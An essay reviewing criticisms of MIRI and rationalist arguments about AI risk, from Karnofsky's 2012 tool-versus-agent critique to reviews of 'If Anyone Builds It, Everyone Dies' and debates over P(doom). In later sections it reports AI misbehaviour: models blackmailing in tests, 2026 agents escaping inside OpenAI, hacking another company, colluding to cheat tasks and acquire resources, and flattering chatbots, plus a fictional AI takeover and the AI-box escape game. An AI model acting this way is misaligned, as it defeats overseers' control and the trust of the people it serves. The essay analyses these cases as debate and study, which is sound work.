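Donors kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky first answered in a post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010). He called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that so many people laughed at the subject, but said that the institute was not a strong opportunity to do good. Two years later he explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which criticised the argument about AI and the organisation separately. He posted the essay on LessWrong because he thought everyone who cared would see it there.

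The institute planned to work out a theory of "Friendliness" that would ensure that the first superhuman machine had values compatible with human ones. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had a proof that its machine was safe, and that a hundred of the cleverest and best-qualified people had checked it. He thought there would still be a more than 90 percent chance that switching the machine on would lead to catastrophe. He quoted Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, who compared the problem to cryptography. Cryptographers have had decades to practise, and they still prove that a system is secure and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Karnofsky's argument rested on the belief that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

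He also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one, but does not drive the car. He described the difference as one of instructions:

- An agent calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D, and then carries out A.
- A tool makes the same calculation and then reports it to the user, with the likely consequences of A and the alternatives.

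A program of the second kind has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. Nearly all existing software worked like this or could easily be made to, and Karnofsky thought intelligent machines would too. People could then use a powerful tool to help design a safe agent, which would make any earlier theory of Friendliness obsolete.

Karnofsky had heard three replies from the institute's supporters. The first was that an AI that rewrote its own code would inevitably become an agent. He answered that it could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, still as a tool. The second was that a tool would have to act to collect data, and he answered that it could ask permission. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was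 therefore security.

His remaining objection was that the institute's forecast depended on too many things going a particular way. He argued that the theory would be irrelevant if lesser AI systems transformed the world first, or if programmers came to build good behaviour into what they meant by "intelligent". He compared working on it so early to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He gave more than 90 percent odds that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or unimportant.

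These were disagreements with a particular research programme more than with the idea that AI is dangerous. Karnofsky mentioned several more familiar doubts, such as whether a superintelligence would bother to attack humans, given that humans would like to be rid of mosquitoes but have not managed it. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only objections.

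### His objections to the organisation

Karnofsky warned that this part might look personal, but he saw no way to avoid it. A charity that proposes to save the world by doing something new is asking donors to trust its people, whereas one that hands out malaria nets can point to results.

Karnofsky was most troubled by their "apparent poorly grounded belief" in their own "superior general rationality". Supporters had pointed him to Yudkowsky's Sequences as proof. He had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he argued that someone can write good essays about what makes a basketball player great without being able to play. Yudkowsky himself had warned against calling anyone a rationalist except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility", and Karnofsky saw no sign of such success. He would have accepted successful businesses, prestigious prizes,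 clear innovations, or wealth and power as evidence.

He expected such a belief to do harm and thought it already was. In his view, a group that fails to persuade people should re-examine its arguments, but the institute seemed to conclude that the people were not rational enough. He also expected it to be inclined to hire people who already agreed with it and to trust its untested theories too much.

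Karnofsky's other criticisms were more ordinary. The institute could not name impressive supporters who endorsed its specific views, since its two best-known backers, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with those views. It set itself few measurable goals. Its staff wrote blog posts and ran rationality training but published little on the problem the institute existed to solve. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, about 22 percent of that year's budget, and Karnofsky had found no satisfactory public account of the theft.

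Some supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for handing over your wallet and relies on you not being certain that the promise is false. He noted that the institute's leaders, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument, so this criticism applies only to some of their followers. He advised donors not to give to the institute for the time being.

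### The replies, and what Karnofsky came to think

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group. In the discussion that followed, he added that when he took over and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

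Some readers found this endearing, but one was alarmed and asked whether the institute, if it had ignored basic handbooks on running a charity, might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another reader, who had watched the same thing happen at two branches of Wikimedia, replied that many small charities go through it. Bad bookkeeping is weak evidence about anyone's ideas on AI, but it is better evidence against a claim to be unusually rational about everything. An insider wondered whether people at the institute reasoned better in general than someone who had kept a small business going for five years.

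Muehlhauser offered the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and the institute's annual conference as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. His own standard was rough, because people get rich or win prizes through luck and connections as well as good judgement. Tests of reasoning and forecasting are a more direct way to check claims of superior rationality.

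The institute did not change its position on tools. Yudkowsky argued that a superhuman program that only gives advice is almost as hard to get right as one that acts, because a subtly wrong calculation stays wrong whether the machine carries out the result or prints it. Other readers added that the most valuable advice would be plans too complicated for anyone to understand, and that people would follow them anyway. Muehlhauser pointed out that even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could still build an agent. A systems administrator described turning tools into agents on a small scale at work, by letting programs act without approval once they reliably gave the right answer.

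The administrator's account turned out to be the best forecast. Like Karnofsky's tools, the first widely used chatbots answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Companies then connected such models to the internet and other software and let them act, because agents are more useful.

Karnofsky changed his mind long before that. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes at length how this happened, and Karnofsky (2016) gave the official summary in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if the experts on AI did not endorse the institute, they presumably had good arguments against it that they had not bothered to write down. He guessed that the arguments had to do with tools and agents.

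In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked in AI. They were mostly uninterested in MIRI's worries or afraid of looking unserious, but they did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing those worries. Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out, thought its arguments were much the same as MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and no AI researcher he came across used his argument about tools. By early 2015 he believed that nobody was really an expert on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some MIRI staff.

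He had been wrong to treat the experts' silence as evidence against the claim, because most of them had not looked into it. Silence counts against a claim when experts have looked into it and would have spoken up if they supported it.

Karnofsky also became less confident in tools. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools, and the neural networks then coming into use were much harder to inspect than he had expected. Later developments have supported his other objections more. Companies did not build today's models by writing down a set of values and proving it safe, and the early theory of Friendliness had little to do with how those models work. Researchers can also test the models and correct some of their faults, which is the sort of feedback Karnofsky wanted. Nobody knows whether that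 will be enough for a machine that can outwit its testers.

Open Philanthropy credits MIRI with fixing some of the faults Karnofsky had complained of, particularly its lack of focus. Muehlhauser said the improvements were under way before the essay appeared, so they were not simply a result of it. Karnofsky had also stopped believing that he should model himself on people with impressive achievements. He now thought such people were often too busy to think carefully about subjects outside their own work. This change of mind weakens the test he had set MIRI in 2012, but it does not show that MIRI's staff had the superior rationality he had failed to find.

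He considered whether his friends had influenced him and judged that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, he joined Anthropic. A critic can fairly discount his word because of these ties, but most of what changed his mind, such as the reception of Bostrom's book, is public.

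By 2016 Karnofsky was himself defending a kind of elitism. Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few key individuals, including him, the most weight in choosing its causes and grants. He compared this to an investment firm, where the leadership's judgement matters a great deal. The comparison is apt, except that grantmakers don't have the financial losses that show investors they have judged badly.

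### Goertzel on "Friendly AI vanguardism"

In a 2015 article, Goertzel reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's collected essays. He found nearly all of Bostrom's main ideas in Yudkowsky, in a blunter form. He named one of these ideas "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that making superintelligence safe is too difficult to entrust to anyone except a chosen few, who must be "extraordinarily rational and intelligent" and want the right things. He comes closest here to the charge of rationality fetishism, though he does not use that phrase.

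Goertzel's evidence against Bostrom consists of quotations, not all of which support his claims. Bostrom wrote that progress on controlling a superintelligence "may be especially contingent on extreme levels of intellectual performance", and that trial and error would be of limited help. That supports the charge of elitism, though Bostrom hedged the statement. He also wrote that an international project to build safe superintelligence would have to be very tightly controlled, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated and able to communicate only through one vetted channel. That supports Goertzel's claims about secrecy.

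But Goertzel also quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that all of humanity could sponsor a project through the United Nations, and that the project could "employ only a single scientist". Goertzel reads this as advice and wonders whether the scientist would be Yudkowsky. Bostrom was distinguishing how many people do the work from how many have a say in its aims, and in his example everyone has a say. A project with a small staff could therefore be democratic on paper, but Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel consulted, doubted that it would stay democratic. He called the scheme "the highway to tyranny", because people with guns and money would control the few who controlled the technology.

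Goertzel says that Yudkowsky states the elitism openly, but he quotes no passage in which Yudkowsky does so. He relies on his memories of the institute's early years, when the informal plan seemed to be to gather brilliant people who would build a Friendly AI in secret, and on its interest in chess champions and winners of mathematics olympiads. The meteorite remark is better evidence, since it shows that Yudkowsky thought almost nobody could replace him. Open Philanthropy also confirms part of the plan, as Karnofsky recalled that the institute's staff thought they might well build general AI themselves, far ahead of anyone else. Neither source mentions secrecy. MIRI later decided to keep much of its research private, but that policy dates from after 2015 and cannot show what Yudkowsky had written earlier.

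Goertzel's complaint that "possible" keeps turning into "likely" is stronger. He points out that Bostrom called a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" although he argues there only that doom is plausible, and that Bostrom wrote no matching chapter about utopia. Goertzel admits that Bostrom never says disaster is probable, and that his own reading is based on tone and emphasis. He objects in particular to the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible in principle. He says the laws of thermodynamics also allow your head to turn into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves Chairman Mao, and that what matters is which minds people are likely to build.

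*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses what Goertzel called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that any superhuman AI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone. Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon, a colleague of Muehlhauser's, had made a similar claim to Goertzel's students in 2010. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He objected that nobody was proposing to pick one at random. She replied that the risk was at least not zero, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

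Goertzel wanted the institute to give up the idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser did not defend the idea, but said that it was a common view at the institute, that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him, and that he would write down whatever he still believed after trying to formalise it. His answer was honest but awkward for an organisation devoted to rationality. Bostrom's book and others have since set out the argument at length, so the complaint that nobody will write it down is out of date. Goertzel's point about random minds still holds, because companies train their models on human writing and human preferences, though this training does not necessarily make the models safe.

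Muehlhauser and Goertzel also argued about rationality. Goertzel saw "a kind of obsession with rationality" around LessWrong. He thought that a typical member was already very rational but not very good at understanding other people, and kept working on rationality instead of social skills. He added that nobody had shown that deliberately using probability theory made people better at achieving their goals. The mathematical case for it assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser agreed that many members should spend less time on rationality and more on social skills, which he had taught at two of the institute's summer camps. But he defended probability theory as an ideal that people could only approximate, and said that science had beaten faith and tradition by approximating it better. Goertzel replied that this view was itself an act of faith.

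Goertzel was an odd person to demand rigour. In the same conversation he said he strongly suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception were real, and he dismissed the idea of a machine that remakes the universe in the shape of Mickey Mouse because its goal would be "out of harmony with the Cosmos". One LessWrong reader took him much less seriously as a thinker about AI afterwards. That was reasonable, but readers can see that an argument is missing without trusting Goertzel, especially since the institute's director agrees that it is. Goertzel likewise made too much of Yudkowsky's admission that he could not remember what his liver does, taking it as a sign of a wider blind spot about living things.

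Goertzel also had an interest in the outcome. He was chairman of an AI company and was building OpenCog, an open-source project to create general AI, which he called "precisely the opposite" of vanguardism. If Bostrom's proposals became law, he might have to stop. He resented being told that he would probably destroy humanity if he succeeded, and said he would give up the work if someone showed him a rational argument for that claim. One of Carrico's readers had quoted him as saying that about $5 million would be enough to bring about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. His confidence that open development would turn out well, which he calls an intuition he cannot prove, therefore deserves the same caution as the institute's confidence that it would not.

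He did correctly predict who would build advanced AI. He thought governments were very unlikely to hand the job to a tiny protected group, and saw that large companies such as Google were already taking it on. Those companies, along with newer ones such as OpenAI and Anthropic, built the leading systems, rather than MIRI's mathematicians or his own volunteers.

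## Style of argument: parables, jargon and numerical probabilities

Goertzel's complaint that "possible" keeps turning into "likely" was partly about wording, and many later critics have said that rationalists' writing style hides the weak points in their arguments. Some of these critics just dislike the prose, but others have found passages that use a story or a number in place of evidence, which is a more serious fault.

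### How to recognise the style

The essays are long. Asterisk complains about a Yudkowsky post of roughly 7,700 words, where the top commenter quotes one paragraph and says it summarises most of the rest. The essays also tend to reason from first principles, starting with a few general claims about minds or incentives and building on them with few citations. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a few lines why a superhuman AI with strange goals would have no use for people, then add, "In a sense, that's all there is to it."

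Many essays include a parable or a thought experiment. In one parable from the same book, gods compete through the species they made, and the ape-god expects to win because its creatures have good brains. The redwood-god objects, "You can't just think your way into orbit." Readers know that the apes reached the moon, so they are ready to believe that intelligence beats claws and poison.

The communities' private vocabulary is large enough that Asterisk suggests selling bingo cards. To "update" is to change a probability after seeing evidence. "Inferential distance" is the number of ideas a listener must learn before an argument makes sense. "Nutpicking" means attacking an opposing view through its weakest real examples, and an "ugh field" is the discomfort that stops someone from thinking about something, such as an unpaid bill. Many posts open with an "epistemic status", a label in which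 the author states their confidence. Rao recalls that the blogger Sarah Perry once parodied these labels with "clown on fire, jumping out of an airplane."

Some of the older texts sound more like scripture. Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" advises, "Let the winds of evidence blow you about as though you are a leaf". An essay in The New Atlantis quotes this line, calls the rationalists "Vulcans", after Mr Spock, and finds their tone "eerily emotionless", a description that doesn't fit the line it quotes. The essay is more convincing on scholarship, the eleventh of the virtues, when it says that LessWrong's writers rarely acknowledge that anyone thought about reason before the late nineteenth century.

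The last feature of this style is the use of numerical probabilities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". Harford (2026) noted in *The problem with P(doom)* that "P(doom)", the term for such figures and short for "probability of doom", had suddenly become mainstream.

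### "Rat Traps"

Sheon Han's *Rat Traps*, published in Asterisk, describes how he found the rationalist blogs in 2015 and enjoyed them for years. He thought the best of them explained difficult ideas well and reviewed books in more depth than newspapers did. By 2024 he was bored. Imitators had copied the original writers' labels and coinages but had less to say, and they drew on the same few books and each other's blogs. Han thinks the community is turning into a fandom, which he considers both less dangerous and less interesting than a cult.

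Han's objection to Yudkowsky is more specific and concerns a post about universal basic income. In it, Yudkowsky asks why poverty survives when humanity has become a hundred times more productive. He imagines a country called Anoxistan, where everyone can have an enormous free flat and good free food, but air is scarce. Han complains that the post hardly discusses the research on basic income and attributes its questions to unnamed friends, who always ask what Yudkowsky wants to answer.

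The story of Anoxistan shows that people can be rich in almost everything and still be desperate if they lack one necessity, so a rise in total output does not have to end poverty. But researchers would need to study rents, wages and prices, rather than add detail to the story, to find out whether poor people in real countries are short of some equivalent of air and whether a basic income would leave them short of it.

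Han says that the main effect of style is often "not aesthetic but epistemic", because a fresh phrase can make people notice a truth they had stopped hearing. "Celebrity is a mask that eats into the face" makes an impression that "Fame can change you" does not. Parables are usually defended on the same grounds, since a teacher needs students to notice the point. The risk is that a fresh phrase works equally well for a false claim.

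### The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and reviewers disagreed about whether it was readable. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, accepted much of the argument but called the style a bigger problem than the content. Its reviewer disliked the smugness, the five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl, and clauses such as "but the researchers could not make it be true, that Sable would get". Book Marks' page of review extracts quotes one critic as saying that the book "reads like a Scientology manual". Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, attributes the comparison to the New York Times and quotes it alongside the physicist Max Tegmark's verdict, "the most important book of the decade". Other critics found the book very readable.

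Bad prose does not make a claim false, but Transformer made a fair point about trust when it said that people who ask for as much as Yudkowsky and Soares do should sound competent. They want an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips. A reader replied by asking which of the book's arguments the reviewer thought were wrong. The review had named one, and the exchange about it is more useful than anything either of them wrote about the prose. The review said that Yudkowsky and Soares could not explain why humans, who are so much cleverer than monkeys, still keep monkeys around. The reader answered that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, and that people have generally chosen timber and farmland over monkeys.

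Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, treated the two complaints separately when he reposted his review. He had since read about an experiment in which AI models judged work positively about 74 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of the time when told that positive judgements would bring "punishment", although the work was identical. Miller took this as a sign that models are guided by the consequences they expect. He moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's position but did not change his mind about the prose.

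Several reviewers wrote mainly about Yudkowsky. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, attributes his argument to an obsession with death. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* uses guilt by association, saying that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story inspired both Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and an activist whose group faces accusations over a string of murders. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, makes the more relevant point that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that someone can be a serial doom-monger "and still be right". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly says that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its claim is correct.

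Clara Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, argues in her review *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a premise it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. Collier thinks this makes sense only if AI leaps from weak to overwhelming so fast that studying today's systems is no help. The introduction covers the leap in two sentences without defending it. Yudkowsky, who had seen an earlier version of the review, told her that his argument did not depend on a leap. She did not see how it could justify such certainty of disaster without one.

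Collier also called the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". Yudkowsky and Soares cite "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for a journalist and became jealous of his wife, as an example of an AI that developed strangely. They do not add that companies had since made such behaviour very rare. They also stress that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, which is why nobody can simply install good values. But in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would write AI line by line and reached the same conclusion. Either this difference matters less than the book suggests, or the earlier argument was flawed.

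Scott Alexander's review was much kinder. He would recommend the book to ordinary readers, and he was glad to see two people state such an alarming view so plainly. But he found a gap in nearly the same place. In the middle of the book, an AI called Sable takes over the world after a company invents a "parallel scaling technique" that suddenly makes it far cleverer. Alexander did not think any such technique existed, and he complained that it supplied exactly the sudden leap that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and most other people worried about AI do not.

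In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubted that people would behave as they do in the story. Sable, the story's AI, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem in mathematics, yet its makers hardly test it for safety, and nobody suspects an AI of the cyberattacks or the plague it starts. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe how, by July 2026, groups of AI agents had got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company. So Yudkowsky and Soares were right that a company could lose track of its own agents. But outsiders had learned of the attack by the end of July and knew by August that it was worse than OpenAI had first implied, which fits Kraus's doubt that the world would fail to notice.

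### What the evolution analogy supports

The book's main argument for expecting AI to have the wrong goals is a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. It produced people who like sex and sugar, and who then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Training an AI is similar in that the procedure keeps whatever changes improve a score, and nobody writes the goal in directly. A system could therefore come to want something that accompanied a high score during training but no longer does later.

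Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep people talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts humans in cages and makes them chat all day. In another, it prefers to talk to artificial partners and kills everyone. In the last, it likes angry conversations best, for no reason anyone could have guessed.

Evolution is a real case, so it is better evidence than the fictional Mink or Anoxistan. It shows that selecting hard for one thing can produce minds that pursue another, so an AI might not pursue what its makers rewarded. But Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". A single case cannot show how often something happens, so they need evidence that training an AI resembles evolution in the relevant ways.

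In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. All three work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say it will help destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer, but readers can check their reasons. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly. In their view, evolution is like training a program that then trains another program, so surprises are to be expected, whereas ordinary training is more like bringing up a child. Kraus adds that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, test the system and change course.

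These differences weaken the analogy considerably, but the replacement has problems too. Barnett and colleagues say that a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it as well. But many medieval Christians were raised in such places and lent at interest anyway. Children also have human brains, which an AI lacks, although it does learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

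Their claim that "you do get what you train for" has another problem. Some chatbots became flatterers because people gave higher ratings to answers that flattered them. The companies that made these chatbots got what they had trained for, but it was not what they wanted. Evolution is a good analogy for a system that learns a different goal from the one its makers rewarded, but many observed failures happen because the makers rewarded the wrong thing.

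On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite real misbehaviour as support, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices rather than alien ones. One reader thought this hardly mattered, because any single human who became superintelligent might be a disaster too. That is a good reason to worry, but the book makes a different argument. The agents of 2026 are similarly awkward for both sides. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, they worked together, without being asked, to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. But a wish to score well is not very alien.

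Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares would count nothing as evidence against them. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to do so, so its behaviour is little evidence of its goals. Barnett and colleagues say that, by this logic, a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody has spent months rewarding the co-worker for seeming nice. If a model would act friendly whatever its goals were, its friendliness is weak evidence of what those goals are. But Yudkowsky and Soares still need to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

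Elsewhere a parable replaces the evidence. Some people think AI will improve slowly enough for engineers to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it doesn't matter how slowly captive dragons grow up, because the grown dragons will "nod and then roast you". The parable assumes that the dragons are hostile and that their keepers learn nothing useful while the dragons are small, which are the two points in dispute.

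Their defenders can say that nobody has to rely on parables about dragons. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case as a short list of claims, the first of which is that AI will not stop at human ability. There is also a more mathematical argument. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals involves keeping one's options open. Their theorem is about perfect strategies, so it does not show what a trained network will do. One good reason to write the argument formally is that it makes this gap easier to see.

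### Multiplying the steps

Sceptics often object that the argument needs too many things to be true at once. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* counts six premises, including that superintelligence is practical to build, that it would be nearly all-powerful, and that it would be unfriendly by default. Suppose there are only five steps and that each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is

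0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 percent

If an argument has five steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59 percent. Someone can therefore find every step convincing and still think the conclusion is only slightly more likely than not. Multiplying the probabilities is a useful check on a long essay, in which each paragraph feels nearly certain and readers can miss how the doubt accumulates.

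The multiplication is only as good as the list of steps. Here is what happens to the two answers if the list is wrong.

| What the list got wrong | Steps at 80% | Steps at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33% | 59% |
| It left out a sixth step, which has an even chance | 16% | 30% |
| There is a second, independent route to disaster, just as likely | 55% | 83% |
| The steps are really one step, and are all true or all false | 80% | 90% |

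Yudkowsky has warned about a mistake in estimating probabilities that he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and multiplied these chances to get about 2 percent. Trump went on to win the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the later ones should rise.

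Alexander discusses the same objection in his review. He says it is hard to choose numbers that put the chance of disaster in the next decade below 5 or 10 percent, and that only somebody oddly both good and bad at probability would manage it. That is too strong, because anyone who gives each of five steps an even chance gets about 3 percent, though a 3 percent chance of everyone dying would still be alarming.

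### Doubt about the model

Rao's charge about doubt fits this example well. Someone can doubt a number within the model, and change 90 percent to 80, without doubting the model by asking whether its five steps are the right ones.

A rationalist could answer that the second kind of doubt can go into the number too. Suppose that she gives each step 80 percent, but is only 60 percent sure that her list describes how things will go. If she thinks the chance of disaster is 10 percent when the list is wrong, her total is

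0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.10 ≈ 24 percent

If she thinks it is 50 percent, the total is 40. So she can express the doubt, but the result now depends heavily on her estimate for cases where her model fails, and by definition she has no model for those. Rao also means that another moral tradition, or somebody's practical experience, may reveal something the calculation cannot represent at all. He thinks rationalists treat such cases as a reason for better analysis, when they should sometimes accept that this kind of analysis does not apply. His objection is most persuasive about values, because no percentage can settle how much the present generation should give up for people who may never exist.

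The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can base a probability on past accidents, and a physicist can calculate one from a tested theory. Extinction from AI has no past cases to count and no tested theory, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. They do not think a government should restrict people's freedom based on a judgement it cannot justify to those who disagree.

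Hubinger's post prompted similar complaints in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worried that journalists who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job will assume it is an expert estimate, when no field has a record of predicting such things. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, thought the number "sounds scientific" and lent authority to a wild claim. She then gave the deadline as 2030, although Hubinger had said "within the next decade", so her readers got a different estimate from the one in the post.

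The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same kind of slip in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He attacked Alexander for putting the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, which he pointed out was higher than the odds of Marco Rubio becoming the next Republican presidential nominee. Pinker added that Alexander had given no dates, but that *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped to write, had named 2027 as the most likely year. But in the passage Pinker quotes from the forecast, the killing happens in mid-2030. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) still credited Pinker for calling such estimates "moods with decimal points".

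People who use numerical probabilities have a good answer to some of these criticisms. Hubinger, Alexander and Yudkowsky could all sign a statement that AI might kill everyone, but Alexander put the chance below 25 percent when he reviewed the book, while Yudkowsky put it at 99.5 percent. This difference explains why Alexander wants AI companies to be more open and Yudkowsky wants to shut their research down. Replacing the numbers with "a serious risk" would hide this important disagreement. It also wouldn't make anyone better informed, because people who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much to worry.

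They also say that stating a probability exposes a belief to correction, but how much it does so depends on the number. Suppose someone is evenly split between Hubinger's 10 percent and a sceptic's 1 percent, and ten years later everyone is still alive. Survival was almost as likely on Hubinger's view (90 percent) as on the sceptic's (99 percent), so confidence in Hubinger's view should fall only from 50 percent to 48. Yudkowsky, by contrast, told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. If Roose dies of old age, that will be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's estimate. Forecasters can earn trust on smaller questions with quick answers, but skill at those may not carry over to a question like this.

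Predictions in words can also be proved wrong if they are specific enough. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) revisits an argument from 2022. Early models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two, and Alexander had predicted that bigger models would. They soon did. He did not need a percentage to make a prediction that could be checked. But when Pinker said in 2023 that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially", he left room to argue about what "exponentially" meant.

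### Thought experiments and real ones

*Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015) is a farewell post by someone who had been running a reading group on Yudkowsky's collected essays. While looking for opposing views to discuss, the organiser decided that philosophers who wrote about advanced technology made worse mistakes than scientists and engineers did. The usual mistake was to draw firm conclusions from thought experiments. For example, people argued that we could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict us. The organiser replied that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can reason about things they cannot picture, such as the eleven dimensions of string theory.

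The post presents asteroid research as the right way to deal with a threat to humanity. When scientists realised an asteroid might hit the Earth, they worked out what they did not know. They built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, sent probes to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired projectiles at targets to measure the damage. The organiser wanted people to study AI in the same way and thought MIRI was not doing so.

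One reader pointed out that this was itself an argument by analogy, because it assumed that experiments should work for AI since they had worked for asteroids. The reader added that nobody can compare a sample of universes with MIRI against a sample without it, and that people who insist on experiments may end up studying whatever is easy to test. Another reader asked whether 3,339,799 is a prime number. Someone might start by saying there is an even chance, then give a much lower figure after remembering that primes get rarer as numbers get bigger. Only about one number in fifteen of that size is prime, so that person has changed their mind for a good reason without doing an experiment. The reply was that mathematics is a special case, and that questions about the world need evidence from outside our heads.

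The organiser did accept that thought experiments have a use. Einstein's had shown people that their ideas about light and motion did not fit together, but it took real experiments to prove him right. This is a sensible view of thought experiments, and the evolution analogy fits it well, since it gives people a reason to test whether AI systems learn the goals their makers intended. A reader had offered Yudkowsky's "AI box" game, in which one person plays a captive AI and tries to talk another into letting it out, as an example of MIRI doing experiments. The organiser could not see what the game tested, since its rules favoured the AI and nobody would guard a real one that way.

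In 2015 it was fair to answer a request for experimental evidence by saying that there was no dangerous AI to experiment on. That excuse has mostly gone, which is why reviewers from opposite sides criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for using so little evidence from current systems. Transformer's reviewer thought this evidence would have strengthened their book's argument, while Barnett and colleagues thought it would have refuted it. Some readers who defended the book against Barnett and colleagues said that the worst behaviour might not appear until systems are much more capable, so its absence now proves little. They may be right, but researchers can test part of this prediction by checking whether each new generation of models schemes more than the last.

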